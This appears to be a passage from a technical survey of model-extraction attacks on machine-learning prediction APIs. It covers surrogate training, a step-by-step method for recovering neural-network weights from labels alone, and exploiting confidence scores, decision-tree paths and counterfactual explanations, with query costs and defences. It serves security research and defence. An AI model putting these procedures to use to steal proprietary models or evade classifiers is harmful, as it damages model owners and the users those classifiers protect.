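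Choosing queries carefully seems to help most when an attacker can make only a few. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the people in a social network. When the query budget was small, choosing queries by clustering covered more classes than choosing them at random, but the difference disappeared as the budget grew. A surrogate can't learn a class that is missing from its training data, so an attacker with a few dozen queries has good reason to spread them out.

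### Accuracy, fidelity and a ceiling on both

If a copy and its target are each right on 90 per cent of inputs, they can still disagree on as many as 20 per cent. Training also limits how closely a copy can match its target, and better queries may not remove that limit. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* reports an experiment in which an attacker labels a set of clothing pictures through the target and trains several surrogates on the same labels, varying only their random starting weights and the order of the training pictures. Agreement was 93.4 per cent on ordinary test pictures, 67.1 per cent on adversarial examples and 60.2 per cent on random noise. Using the target's own random choices as well raised agreement on test pictures only to 93.7 per cent, because graphics processors introduce small variations.

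On the remaining test pictures, the surrogate's label depends on chance rather than on the target's answers. This ceiling applies to one fixed set of labels, and an attacker could raise it by sending more queries where the surrogates disagree, as the committee rule does. But away from the natural data, the surrogates disagreed on about four in ten inputs, and there are far more possible inputs there than anyone could query. Removing that disagreement requires an attack that works out the weights directly instead of training on labels.

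### How much the attacker's own data contributes

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that researchers credit clever querying for results that came from the attacker's data. They describe an attacker by the data it holds from the target's own distribution, the other data it can get, and its policy for choosing queries. Published attacks differ in all three at once, so a better result may have little to do with the policy.

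The baseline attacker queries a random part of the target's real training set, with no policy for choosing queries, and trains a copy on the answers. On CIFAR-10, where the target was 95.5 per cent accurate, querying a tenth of the training images gave a copy with 79.2 per cent accuracy, and querying half of them gave 92.1 per cent. Adding queries from other sources raised accuracy by up to 50 points for an attacker with only 1 per cent of the training images, but by at most 1.4 points for an attacker with half of them.

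Shafran and colleagues then replaced the target's answers with the true labels from the dataset. The copies were nearly as accurate and learned at the same speed. They therefore see the target as a labelling service, which an attacker could replace by hiring people. They also cite research on active learning, where the best methods on CIFAR-10 add at most 7 per cent when the learner can label a twentieth of the data, and at most 5 per cent when it can label a tenth. If extraction is active learning, it would be surprising for attackers to do much better.

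*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* also supports their emphasis on data. It gave an attacker all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without labels, and the attacker didn't choose which ones to query. With semi-supervised learning, which also trains on unlabelled images by guessing their labels, 250 queries produced a copy with 88.0 per cent accuracy. Ordinary training needed more than 4,000 queries to do as well. No selection rule in ActiveThief reduced the number of queries by anything close to that factor of 16.

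An attacker without realistic data can compensate with a huge number of queries. Data-free extraction trains a second network to generate inputs on which the surrogate and the target disagree. The version that Shafran and colleagues tested uses 20 million queries. They put the cost of human labels for the whole CIFAR-10 dataset at $2,000 to $2,400, so the attack saves money only if a query costs less than about $0.00012. The attack would cost $2,000 at the Amazon price quoted earlier, which is roughly break-even, and $10,000 at Microsoft's price.

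The economic conclusion is weaker for an attacker who does have the images. Shafran and colleagues put the cost of a human label at 4 cents, while a query at Amazon's price costs a hundredth of a cent. Labelling 3,000 images would cost $120 with people and 30 cents through the API. Even if the attacker uses the target only to label images, it can still do so at a four-hundredth of the price. Shafran and colleagues also acknowledge that people who can label medical images are expensive.

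A copy can also be more accurate when it is trained on a strong target's outputs than on the true labels. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* attacked a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. Training the copy on the classifier's scores for a tenth of ImageNet, instead of on ImageNet's own labels, raised its top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) from 83.5 to 84.8 per cent. More importantly, Shafran and colleagues measure accuracy, but an attacker planning an evasion needs to know where the target goes wrong, and true labels contain no information about that.

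### When a rough copy is enough

Adversarial examples made for one model often fool another that does the same task, a property called transfer. An attacker can therefore query the target only to train the surrogate, then produce any number of evasive inputs without further queries. The 800 queries in the Amazon experiment yielded about 9,600 mislabelled digits. HopSkipJump needs hundreds or thousands of queries for each image, but it finds much smaller changes.

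Papernot and colleagues mainly used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every feature by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the surrogate's error:

*x*\* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(*x*, *y*)).

Only the signs matter, so the surrogate can be badly wrong about the sizes. Suppose the target is the filter that scores a message as 2*s* + *c*, and a poor surrogate has learned *s* + 3*c*. Their boundaries are 45 degrees apart, but lowering *s* and *c* helps a message pass under both, so the method makes exactly the same change for either.

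The attack tolerates even more errors in the surrogate when the input has many features. Suppose a linear classifier of digit images uses 784 equally important pixels, and the surrogate gets only 60 per cent of the weights' signs right. About 470 pixels then push the score the right way and 314 push it the wrong way, for a net effect of about 157 pixels. Random signs would typically give a net effect of about 28.

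A more accurate surrogate usually gives better transfer, although a rough copy can be enough. Across the nine surrogate designs that Papernot and colleagues compared on digits, accuracy ranged from 69 to 83 per cent and transfer from 43 to 76 per cent, with a correlation of about 0.88. They nevertheless conclude that accuracy has no strong correlation with transfer, citing a traffic sign surrogate that was 60 per cent accurate and did at least as well as others with 71 per cent.

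Active selection also adds little when the surrogates are used to attack the target. Pal and colleagues altered test images to fool their surrogates, changing each pixel by 0.25, and counted how many the target mislabelled. On CIFAR-10, the target mislabelled 85.8 per cent of the images with random selection and between 84.3 and 85.3 per cent with the active rules. On traffic signs, every method gave between 93.3 and 93.8 per cent. A rule stood out only on digits, where selecting queries close to the surrogate's boundary gave 59.6 per cent and random selection gave 49.8.

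Moshruba and Parsa's CIFAR-10 copies agreed with the target on less than a third of test images, but examples made with them still changed the target's label in 44 to 51 per cent of cases. Some of that may be due to the size of the changes, since random distortion that large might also have flipped some labels. Targeted attacks succeeded in at most 6.4 per cent of cases, because the surrogate must reproduce which class lies beyond each part of the boundary, and these copies didn't. On digits, where the best copy agreed with the target on 98.4 per cent of images, targeted examples succeeded half the time.

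Transfer also fails if the target has no adversarial examples within the size of change the attacker can make. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with changes of 0.3, and examples of that size made with a surrogate then fooled it only 1.3 per cent of the time. When they trained with changes of 0.15 instead, the same attacks succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time.

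## Recovering a neural network's weights from labels alone

An attacker can recover almost all the weights of a small neural network from labels alone. The resulting copy agrees with the target even on random noise, where trained surrogates tend to do badly. The attack takes far more queries than training a surrogate. In the first complete demonstration on trained networks, recovering about 13,500 parameters took more than five billion queries, and the networks had to accept any numbers as inputs.

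### Why the boundary bends

These attacks target networks made of ReLU neurons. A neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive, and it outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network acts as a linear function and its decision boundary is flat. The boundary bends where a neuron switches, because the linear function changes there.

Suppose we add a neuron to the two-feature spam filter that responds to messages with many more capitals than sales words. The neuron outputs *c* − *s* − 0.2 when this is positive and zero otherwise. The filter now blocks a message if 2*s* + *c* plus the neuron's output exceeds 0.8. Where the neuron outputs zero, the boundary is still 2*s* + *c* = 0.8. Where its output is positive, the total is *s* + 2*c* − 0.2, so the boundary is *s* + 2*c* = 1.

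In the square of possible messages, the boundary starts at the bottom edge, at (*s*, *c*) = (0.4, 0), and climbs steeply to the left. It has a corner at (0.2, 0.4), then rises gently to the left edge at (0, 0.5). The corner lies on the line *c* = *s* + 0.2, where the neuron switches.

An attacker who finds the corner therefore has one point on the neuron's line. If the filter had a third label, such as "newsletter", another boundary might cross the same line and bend at (0.5, 0.7). The line through the two corners would be *c* = *s* + 0.2, which would give the neuron's weights, −1 and 1, up to a common factor. The corners don't show on which side of the line the neuron is active.

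With more inputs, the attacker also uses the boundary normals on the two sides of a bend. If *w* is the neuron's list of weights, the normals satisfy

*v*_on = *v*_off + β*w*,

where β measures how strongly the neuron affects the decision. In the example, (1, 2) = (2, 1) + (−1, 1). The attacker can't simply subtract one normal from the other, because labels reveal each normal only up to an unknown factor. But *w* must lie in the plane that the two normals span. Two bends caused by the same neuron give two planes that both contain *w*, while the planes of two unrelated bends almost never share a direction if there are four or more inputs. A shared direction thus shows that the bends belong together and also gives the neuron's weights, up to a factor.

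The surface where a neuron in a deeper layer switches on or off is bent in the space of the network's inputs, but flat in the space of the previous layer's outputs. An attacker who has recovered the first layer can compute its outputs for any input, treat them as inputs to the second layer, recover that layer, and continue layer by layer.

### From raw outputs to labels

Cryptographers took up this problem because a neural network resembles a block cipher, which alternates secret linear steps with public nonlinear ones. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the main advances. A 2020 attack relied on the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. As the attacker moves along a straight line between two inputs, the slope of the logits changes abruptly whenever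 a neuron switches on or off. From these changes, the attacker could recover each neuron's weights up to sign with a polynomial number of queries, but then had to try almost every combination of signs, which took exponential time. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time by comparing how quickly the logits change on the two sides of a switch. *Navigating the Deep* later demonstrated the whole logit-based attack on trained networks.

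None of this works with labels alone, because the label usually stays the same when a neuron switches. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) note that earlier researchers had recommended label-only access as a defence for this reason, then show how to get around it. Their attack works on networks with a single output. For *n* neurons in *k* hidden layers, it needs on the order of 2^*n* queries and 2^(*n*² + *n* + *k*) computation steps, ignoring smaller factors. Four neurons in two layers require about four million steps, but ten neurons would require more than 10³³, too many for any computer to finish.

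Some of the target networks had as many as 100,000 parameters. But according to Carlini and colleagues, none had more than four neurons, so nearly all of those parameters must have been weights on the inputs.

### Following the boundary from bend to bend

The attack by Carlini and colleagues was the first label-only attack for which they could argue that both the queries and the computing time grow only polynomially. It works as follows:

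1. Pick two random inputs with different labels and run a binary search between them to find a point on the boundary.
2. Find a second boundary point nearby. Follow the line through the two points until it leaves the boundary, which means that the boundary has bent.
3. Find the boundary again just past the bend, and measure the normal on each side.
4. Repeat this many times, group the bends by neuron, and compute each neuron's weights up to sign.
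5. Find the sign of each neuron in the layer.
6. Use the recovered layer to compute the inputs to the next one, and go back to step 4.

Step 3 needs far more precision than HopSkipJump's random probes provide. The attacker shifts one input by a tiny amount, then uses binary search to find how much another input must change to return to the boundary. On the line 2*s* + *c* = 0.8, raising *s* by 0.001 requires lowering *c* by 0.002, so *s* has twice the weight of *c*. A network with 3,072 inputs requires 3,071 such searches for each normal.

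An attacker needs more bends to recover the weights of deeper layers. When a neuron in the previous layer is off, it outputs zero, so the bend carries no information about the weight attached to that neuron. The attacker has to collect bends until each neuron in the previous layer has been on for at least one of them. In the network that Carlini and colleagues tested, some neurons were rarely on. A few thousand bends were enough for the early layers, but the later ones could require millions.

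The sign matters because it determines when the neuron is on. Multiplying a neuron's weights by 3 changes nothing if the next layer divides its output by 3, but multiplying them by −1 turns the neuron on where it was off and off where it was on. To find the sign, Carlini and colleagues measure how far the boundary runs on each side of a bend before it bends again.

Suppose a small step changes the target neuron's sum by ε. The paper estimates that each of the *d* neurons in its layer then changes by about ε/√*d*, for a combined length of about ε. On the side where the target neuron is on, its own change of ε increases the total length to about √2·ε, while on the other side it adds nothing. Neurons in later layers should therefore change about 1.4 times as fast on the "on" side and reach their own switching points sooner. The measured ratio was about 1.2.

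The attacker walks along the boundary in both directions from a bend, ignores any bends caused by neurons in earlier layers, and records which direction reaches a later neuron's bend first. A single test is often wrong, so the attacker repeats it at many bends and takes the majority result. Reaching 99 per cent confidence takes about 100 bends if 65 per cent of the results are right, and about 1,000 if only 55 per cent are.

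Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. They identified every sign correctly and recovered the weights, usually to at least 18 bits of precision (about one part in 260,000). The two stages took about 16 and 8.5 hours on a 256-core machine.

However, the researchers used information that no API customer would have. They computed the normals from the network's own weights instead of measuring them, and assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. They also left out the grouping of bends, which they expected to take weeks. The figure of nearly a million parameters therefore comes from testing parts of the attack separately, so measurement errors could not build up from layer to layer.

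### Neurons that almost never switch

A neuron that never switches between on and off causes no bends in the decision boundary. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue that neurons that almost never switch undermine the claim that extraction is polynomial. They call such a neuron dead if it is almost always off and persistent if it is almost always on. If a neuron is on for a fraction *p* of inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In their experiments, the number of bends the attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to this probability. For a neuron that is off for one input in a million, the probability is about two in a million.

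Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers of up to 256 neurons on pictures of digits and clothing, then fed them random noise. In each layer, they found the neuron that was least often on and the one least often off. These lowest frequencies fell exponentially with depth, so the number of random queries needed to make every neuron switch grows exponentially as networks get deeper. They measured this trend in one type of network with one way of choosing inputs, and an attacker might find rare switches faster by searching for them deliberately. Still, it contradicts the assumption that a polynomial number of random queries will always produce enough bends.

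An attacker can leave out dead neurons and still be right on almost every input. But a persistent neuron keeps feeding a changing value into the next layer, and an attacker who treats that value as zero will recover the next layer's weights incorrectly. Ito and colleagues left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but it then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the target's width.

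Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a neuron that is always on has no kink and is simply a linear function. Suppose such a neuron outputs *p* = *s* + 3*c*, a neuron that the attacker has already recovered outputs *h*, and a neuron in the next layer switches where 2*h* + *p* = 1. An attacker who doesn't know about *p* can't make sense of the bends, because they occur at many different values of *h*. Replacing *p* with its formula gives

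2*h* + *s* + 3*c* = 1,

which is a flat surface in terms of *h*, *s* and *c* together. From enough bends, the attacker can find the coefficients 2, 1 and 3 up to a common factor, and the last two are the weights of the hidden neuron.

Because *h* depends on *s* and *c*, comparing bends in pairs no longer reliably shows which ones belong together, but comparing them in groups of three or four was enough in the networks Ito and colleagues tested. If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only a mixture of their weights from each neuron in the next layer. An attacker who collects as many different mixtures as there are persistent neurons can build replacements that carry the same information to the next layer. In one test, the method recovered the combined effect of 13 persistent neurons in a 256-neuron layer almost perfectly.

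The copy is right as long as the dead and persistent neurons stay in their usual states. If there are ten of them and each changes state on at most one input in a million, the copy can be wrong for this reason on at most one input in 100,000. But the experiments assumed the attacker could locate bends without error. Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and Carlini and colleagues' attack as "entirely theoretical".

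### A complete attack on trained networks

A year later, the same researchers carried out the whole attack using only labels. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) explain in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that finding the signs had been the main obstacle. Following the boundary takes many queries, and a small error in the normal can be mistaken for a bend. Carlini and colleagues had since added a label-only demonstration to their paper, but its target was an artificial network with 32 inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, whose weights made the signs unusually easy to find.

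The new method finds the signs without further queries by comparing each normal with *w*. The attacker already has both normals and knows *w* up to sign. In the equation *v*_on = *v*_off + β*w*, the "on" normal includes a positive or negative multiple of the neuron's weights *w*, which the "off" normal lacks. Over many bends, the "on" normal should therefore align more strongly with *w*, positively or negatively. In trained networks, many neurons in a layer have similar weights, so Ito and colleagues first correct for the directions these neurons share.

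They estimate that about 45 bends per neuron are enough for a clear result. On a digit classifier with five layers of 128 neurons, they used 50 bends per neuron and got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five. When they instead walked along the boundary from the same bends, they got 337 right. Both methods used error-free normals in this comparison.

In deep layers, unrelated bends can appear to belong together, leading the attacker to infer a neuron that doesn't exist. The attacker therefore works out where else the supposed neuron should bend the boundary and checks whether it does. If some of a neuron's weights are missing, the attacker looks for bends that reveal them, or recovers them through the next layer with cross-layer extraction.

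The full attack targeted networks with 784 inputs, ten outputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Agreement is the share of 100,000 random-noise inputs to which the copy and the target gave the same label. The costs in the table are based on Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction.

| Target | Parameters | Bends collected | Queries | Agreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four layers | 13,546 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% | $530,000 |
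| Clothing, four layers | 13,546 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% | $530,000 |
| Digits, six layers | 14,090 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.95% | $10.6 million |
| Clothing, six layers | 14,090 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.74% | $10.6 million |

For comparison, surrogates trained on identical labels in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* agreed with each other on only about 60 per cent of noise inputs. Once scaled to length 1, each hidden neuron's recovered weight vector was also within 0.00001 of the true one.

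The attack recovered every neuron in both four-layer networks, so the 1.5 per cent disagreement on digits probably comes from numerical errors. The six-layer copies lack three neurons for digits and one for clothing, each active on at most 1 per cent of noise inputs. If these neurons are active more often on real pictures, as they may be, the copies would agree with their targets less often on the inputs that customers send.

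### What the queries pay for

The attack used nearly all its queries to collect bends in the decision boundary, and each bend took about 265,000 queries. The attack has to find the boundary's normal on both sides of each bend, and each of a normal's 784 coordinates takes a precise binary search. At a thousand queries a second, the attack would take two months on a four-layer network and more than three years on a six-layer one.

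Few attackers would pay half a million dollars to recover the exact weights of a digit classifier with 13,546 parameters. Pal and colleagues' surrogate for a digit classifier agreed with its target on 98 per cent of test images after 30,000 queries, which would cost $3. Exact recovery makes sense only for an attacker who needs the copy to be right on unusual inputs or wants the weights themselves.

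The attack may be possible with far fewer queries. Writing down 13,546 parameters to five decimal places takes about 225,000 bits, and a label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. By this rough count, an attacker needs at least about 70,000 queries, and the actual attack used about 75,000 times as many. The best attack on linear classifiers came within 8 per cent of the equivalent minimum. It is unknown whether an attack on neural networks could come similarly close, but providers shouldn't assume that it will always take five billion queries.

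### Convolutional networks and unknown architectures

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. The same kernel applies at every position, so bends from many neurons give information about the same few weights. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in the first label-only attack on convolutional networks with max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. Max pooling adds another kind of bend where two of these outputs tie for the largest.

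The attack's main target was LeNet-5, a small classic network. The attack recovered the network's two convolutional layers in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries, which would cost roughly $210,000. An earlier attack on the same layers used raw outputs and needed 164 million queries, so using only labels took about 13 times as many. These figures exclude the fully connected layers that follow.

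The same paper gives a faster way to group bends. The method computes an approximate list of weights from each bend and groups the bends whose lists point in nearly the same or opposite directions. Grouping 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the method of Carlini and colleagues. On a fully connected network with four layers of 64 neurons, Chen and colleagues used only labels to recover the first two layers and 26 neurons of the third, all up to sign. Faster grouping saves computing time, but the attacker still needs queries to find the bends.

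All the attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the architecture, which companies usually keep secret. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, show that an attacker can work out a convolutional network's architecture from its recovered weights. A neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its weights are zero everywhere else. If the nonzero weights form a 5 by 5 square, the kernel is 5 by 5. If the squares of neighbouring neurons are offset by two pixels, the kernel moves two pixels at a time. A neuron whose weights are nonzero everywhere belongs to a fully connected layer.

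An attacker can work out how many different kernels the layer has from repeated values among the weights, and the size of the pooling window from bends caused by ties. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, from raw outputs and from labels, with a few extra queries. They regard finding the layer sizes of fully connected networks as a solved problem. Keeping the architecture secret therefore adds little protection once an attacker can measure the bends.

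### What the attacks assume

The most restrictive remaining assumption is that the API accepts any real numbers as inputs. The demonstrations used input values with many decimal places and no limits on their size, including negative brightness values. An API that takes only 8-bit image files would round away the tiny shifts needed to measure a normal, as it would with HopSkipJump's probes. The attack also doesn't work on text classifiers that accept only whole words, because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

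The attacks also need very precise arithmetic inside the target. Researchers usually assume 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Companies often run networks with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven, or with fewer bits. Rounding makes the boundary's exact position harder to locate, and errors in one layer carry over to the next. No experiment described here shows that the label-only attack works at lower precision.

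The attack also requires a boundary with sharp bends. Many newer networks, including most large language models, use smooth units in place of ReLU, so their boundaries curve gradually instead.

Finally, the targets have been small. Researchers have recovered one layer of large commercial language models, but they used confidence scores. The largest trained network in the complete label-only attack had 14,090 parameters. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and takes 150,528 inputs, 192 times as many as the digit classifiers. If the number of queries needed per bend grows in proportion to the number of inputs, a single bend would take about 51 million queries and cost $5,100. Even the attack on the smallest networks needed 20,000 bends.

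## What confidence scores and explanations reveal

Copying a linear classifier with 64 features took 900 queries when the API returned only labels. If the API adds a confidence score to each label, 65 queries are enough, and if it explains its decisions, one or two may be enough. Scores also greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy small neural networks and decision trees. In published experiments, attacks needed roughly 15 to 100 times as many queries when the API withheld scores. But an attacker can still use labels to measure how far an input lies from the boundary, and can use this distance in place of the missing score.

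### One equation per score

A logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its weighted sum into a probability. With weights *w* and a constant β, the score for the positive class is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + β))).

An attacker who sees *p* can undo the conversion:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + β.

The attacker chose *x* and can compute the left-hand side, so each answer gives one linear equation in the *d* weights and β. With *d* + 1 independent equations, the attacker can solve for the whole model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this attack on a range of models.

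Suppose the two-feature spam filter is a logistic regression with weights 2 and 1 and β = −0.8. The attacker sends three messages:

| *s* | *c* | Spam score *p* | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3100 | −0.8 | β = −0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7685 | 1.2 | *w*ₛ + β = 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5498 | 0.2 | *w*_c + β = 0.2 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives weights of 2 and 1. Binary search needed about twenty labels to find the ratio of these weights to within one per cent. With three scores, an attacker can find the weights themselves, including their scale, which cannot be determined from any number of labels.

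Using confidence scores, Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. With labels alone, training a surrogate took 827 queries on average to reach 99 per cent agreement, and Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050. With scores, the attacker can also choose all the inputs in advance and send them as a single batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, which is a problem for a company that hopes to recover its training costs through prediction fees.

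Neural networks give nonlinear equations, so Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy to reproduce the scores instead of solving for the weights directly. Their networks had a single layer of 20 hidden units. Copies trained on scores agreed with their targets on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs after 5,410 queries on average. Copies trained only on labels agreed on 99.2 per cent of test data and 98.2 per cent of random inputs after 108,200 queries, 20 times as many. These results don't show that the same ratio holds for large networks.

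An attacker who recovers a model's parameters can sometimes recover training data too. A kernel classifier stores training examples, and these are among the unknowns in the equations the attacker solves. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a kernel logistic regression model that stored 20 handwritten digits. They recovered recognisable versions of the digits using 50,000 equations, which takes about 5,000 queries at ten scores each.

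A copy can also reduce the number of queries needed for later privacy attacks. An earlier attack reconstructed people's faces from a face recognition model by searching for the image with the highest score for each person. It took about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model first, with 41,216 queries, and then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer.

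### Finding the paths in a decision tree

Solving equations doesn't work on a decision tree, because every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score. But different leaves often have different scores, so an attacker can use the label and score together to tell which leaf an input reached.

Suppose a decision tree returns "spam, 0.91" if a message's share of capitals, *c*, exceeds 0.3. Otherwise, it checks the share of sales words, *s*, and returns "spam, 0.84" if *s* exceeds 0.35 and "legitimate, 0.97" if not. An attacker starts with a message at *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1 and gets "spam, 0.84". Raising *c* to 1 changes the result to "spam, 0.91", so the attacker runs a binary search on *c* and finds the threshold at 0.3. With labels alone, the attacker would have seen "spam" both times and missed this split. With *c* back at 0.1, lowering *s* to 0 gives "legitimate, 0.97", and a second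 search finds the threshold at 0.35.

In the basic path-finding attack on a decision tree, the attacker varies one feature at a time, finds every value at which the leaf changes, and repeats the process from each new leaf. If two leaves have the same label and score, the attacker can miss the split between them.

A faster version works on services that accept incomplete inputs. BigML, which hosts models for customers, let users leave features blank. A query moved down the decision tree until it reached a test on a blank feature, and the service returned the label and score stored at that point. An empty query therefore stops at the first test. The attacker fills in one feature at a time, and only the feature used in that test changes the result. After finding its threshold, the attacker repeats the process for the next test on each branch. In 2026, Sander and colleagues still cited BigML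 as an example of a platform that accepts incomplete queries.

Tramèr and colleagues compared the two versions on public trees from BigML. Agreement here is on test data.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct label–score pairs | Complete inputs: queries | Agreement | Incomplete inputs: queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.2% | 21,808 | 99.7% |
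| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.5% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.1% | 4,081 | 99.8% |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |

For the spam tree, the basic attack produced a copy that matched the original's predictions on 100 per cent of random inputs but only 87.2 per cent of real emails. Real emails presumably cluster in small leaves that random inputs rarely reach, so a test on random inputs alone would have missed the copy's errors.

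### Attacks on BigML and Amazon

Tramèr and colleagues tested this live by setting up the credit tree as a paid model in one BigML account and using a second account to copy it. They recovered the tree's exact structure with 1,150 incomplete queries in ten and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for replies. A customer who expected to make more than 1,150 predictions would have saved money by copying the tree first.

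Amazon's service used logistic regression, but by default it first divided each numerical feature into ranges, or bins, and gave each bin its own weight. It didn't publish the edges of the bins, but the score jumped whenever a value crossed one, so Tramèr and colleagues could find the edges by line search and then solve for the weights. The service also set blank features to zero, which made this easier because a query with only one feature filled in produced an equation with a single unknown weight.

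Copying a model that predicted people's incomes took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Copying a digit classifier without bins took 650 queries and cost 7 cents. Both copies matched their targets on every input tested. Because Amazon had placed the bin edges so that each bin held an equal share of the training data, the edges also showed how that data was distributed.

### Rounding the scores

An API can round its confidence scores to make them less useful to attackers while keeping them useful to customers. BigML already rounded to five decimal places, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on attacks that copied logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

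In the three-query example, the scores rounded to two places are 0.31, 0.77 and 0.55, and solving the equations with them gives weights of about 2.008 and 1.001. Rounding introduces more error when scores are near 0 or 1. A reported score of 0.50 narrows the weighted sum to a range of 0.04, but a score of 0.99 leaves a range of about 1.1. An attacker can therefore reduce the error by choosing inputs near the boundary, and can average out the rest with extra queries.

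Rounding protects decision trees more, because it gives more leaves the same score. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but it had no effect on the tax and email importance trees until Tramèr and colleagues rounded to two. Rounding confidence scores did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

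### Counterfactual explanations

An attacker who wants to evade a classifier can sometimes use a counterfactual explanation directly as the evading input. HopSkipJump uses thousands of queries to search for a nearby input just across the boundary, while an exact counterfactual gives the nearest one in a single response.

A counterfactual explanation can also be enough to copy a linear classifier. For the blocked advertisement at *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4, the counterfactual is the nearest passing point in straight-line distance, (0.26, 0.28). The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. This path changes *s* by 0.24 and *c* by 0.12, so their weights must be in the ratio two to one. Since the counterfactual lies on the boundary, the attacker can work out that the boundary is 2*s* + *c* = 0.8.

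Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one counterfactual reveals the boundary of any linear classifier, however many features it has, if the company uses a smooth measure of distance. A ball growing around the original input first touches the boundary at the counterfactual. When the distance measure is smooth, the ball has no corners, so only one flat surface can touch it at that point without cutting into it, and that surface must be the boundary.

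If the company instead measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, the ball becomes a diamond. A corner of the diamond usually touches the boundary, and many flat surfaces could touch that corner. For the same advertisement, the nearest passing message is (0.2, 0.4), with fewer sales words and the same share of capitals. The lines 2*s* + *c* = 0.8 and 3*s* + *c* = 1 both fit this answer. A second explanation, for a blocked message at (0.5, 0), gives (0.4, 0), and only the first line passes through both passing messages.

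For distances of this kind, Otto and colleagues show that *d* + 1 counterfactuals are enough, unless the first input lies on the boundary. The first counterfactual reveals a direction from any input to its nearest boundary point. The attacker then chooses *d* more inputs whose counterfactuals give independent equations. With 64 features, this takes 65 queries, the same number as with scores.

Some companies may prefer robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough past the boundary that a small later change won't reverse the decision. Otto and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this safety margin. The attacker then needs the same number of counterfactuals as before, plus a label query to pair with each one. That means one pair for a smooth distance and *d* + 1 pairs otherwise. They describe the extra queries as an additional layer of privacy, but this adds little protection because an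 explanation normally comes with the decision it explains, so the attacker already has the label. Keeping the margin secret wouldn't help much either, at least with a smooth distance. The counterfactual would still reveal the direction of the normal, and about ten label queries between the original input and the counterfactual would locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between them.

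Real explanations are often inexact, which gives stronger protection. Otto and colleagues assume that the API always finds the nearest counterfactual, accepts any real numbers and can suggest changing any feature. In practice, companies often use approximate search methods, and a bank can't sensibly advise an applicant to change their age. No one has shown how many queries an attack would need under these limits.

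### Counterfactuals for nonlinear models

Even when the boundary is curved, an exact counterfactual gives a point on it and shows that every closer input has the original label. If the company uses straight-line distance and the boundary is smooth, the counterfactual also gives the normal at that point. Dissanayake and Dutta, cited by Otto and colleagues, use such explanations to approximate convex boundaries with flat pieces.

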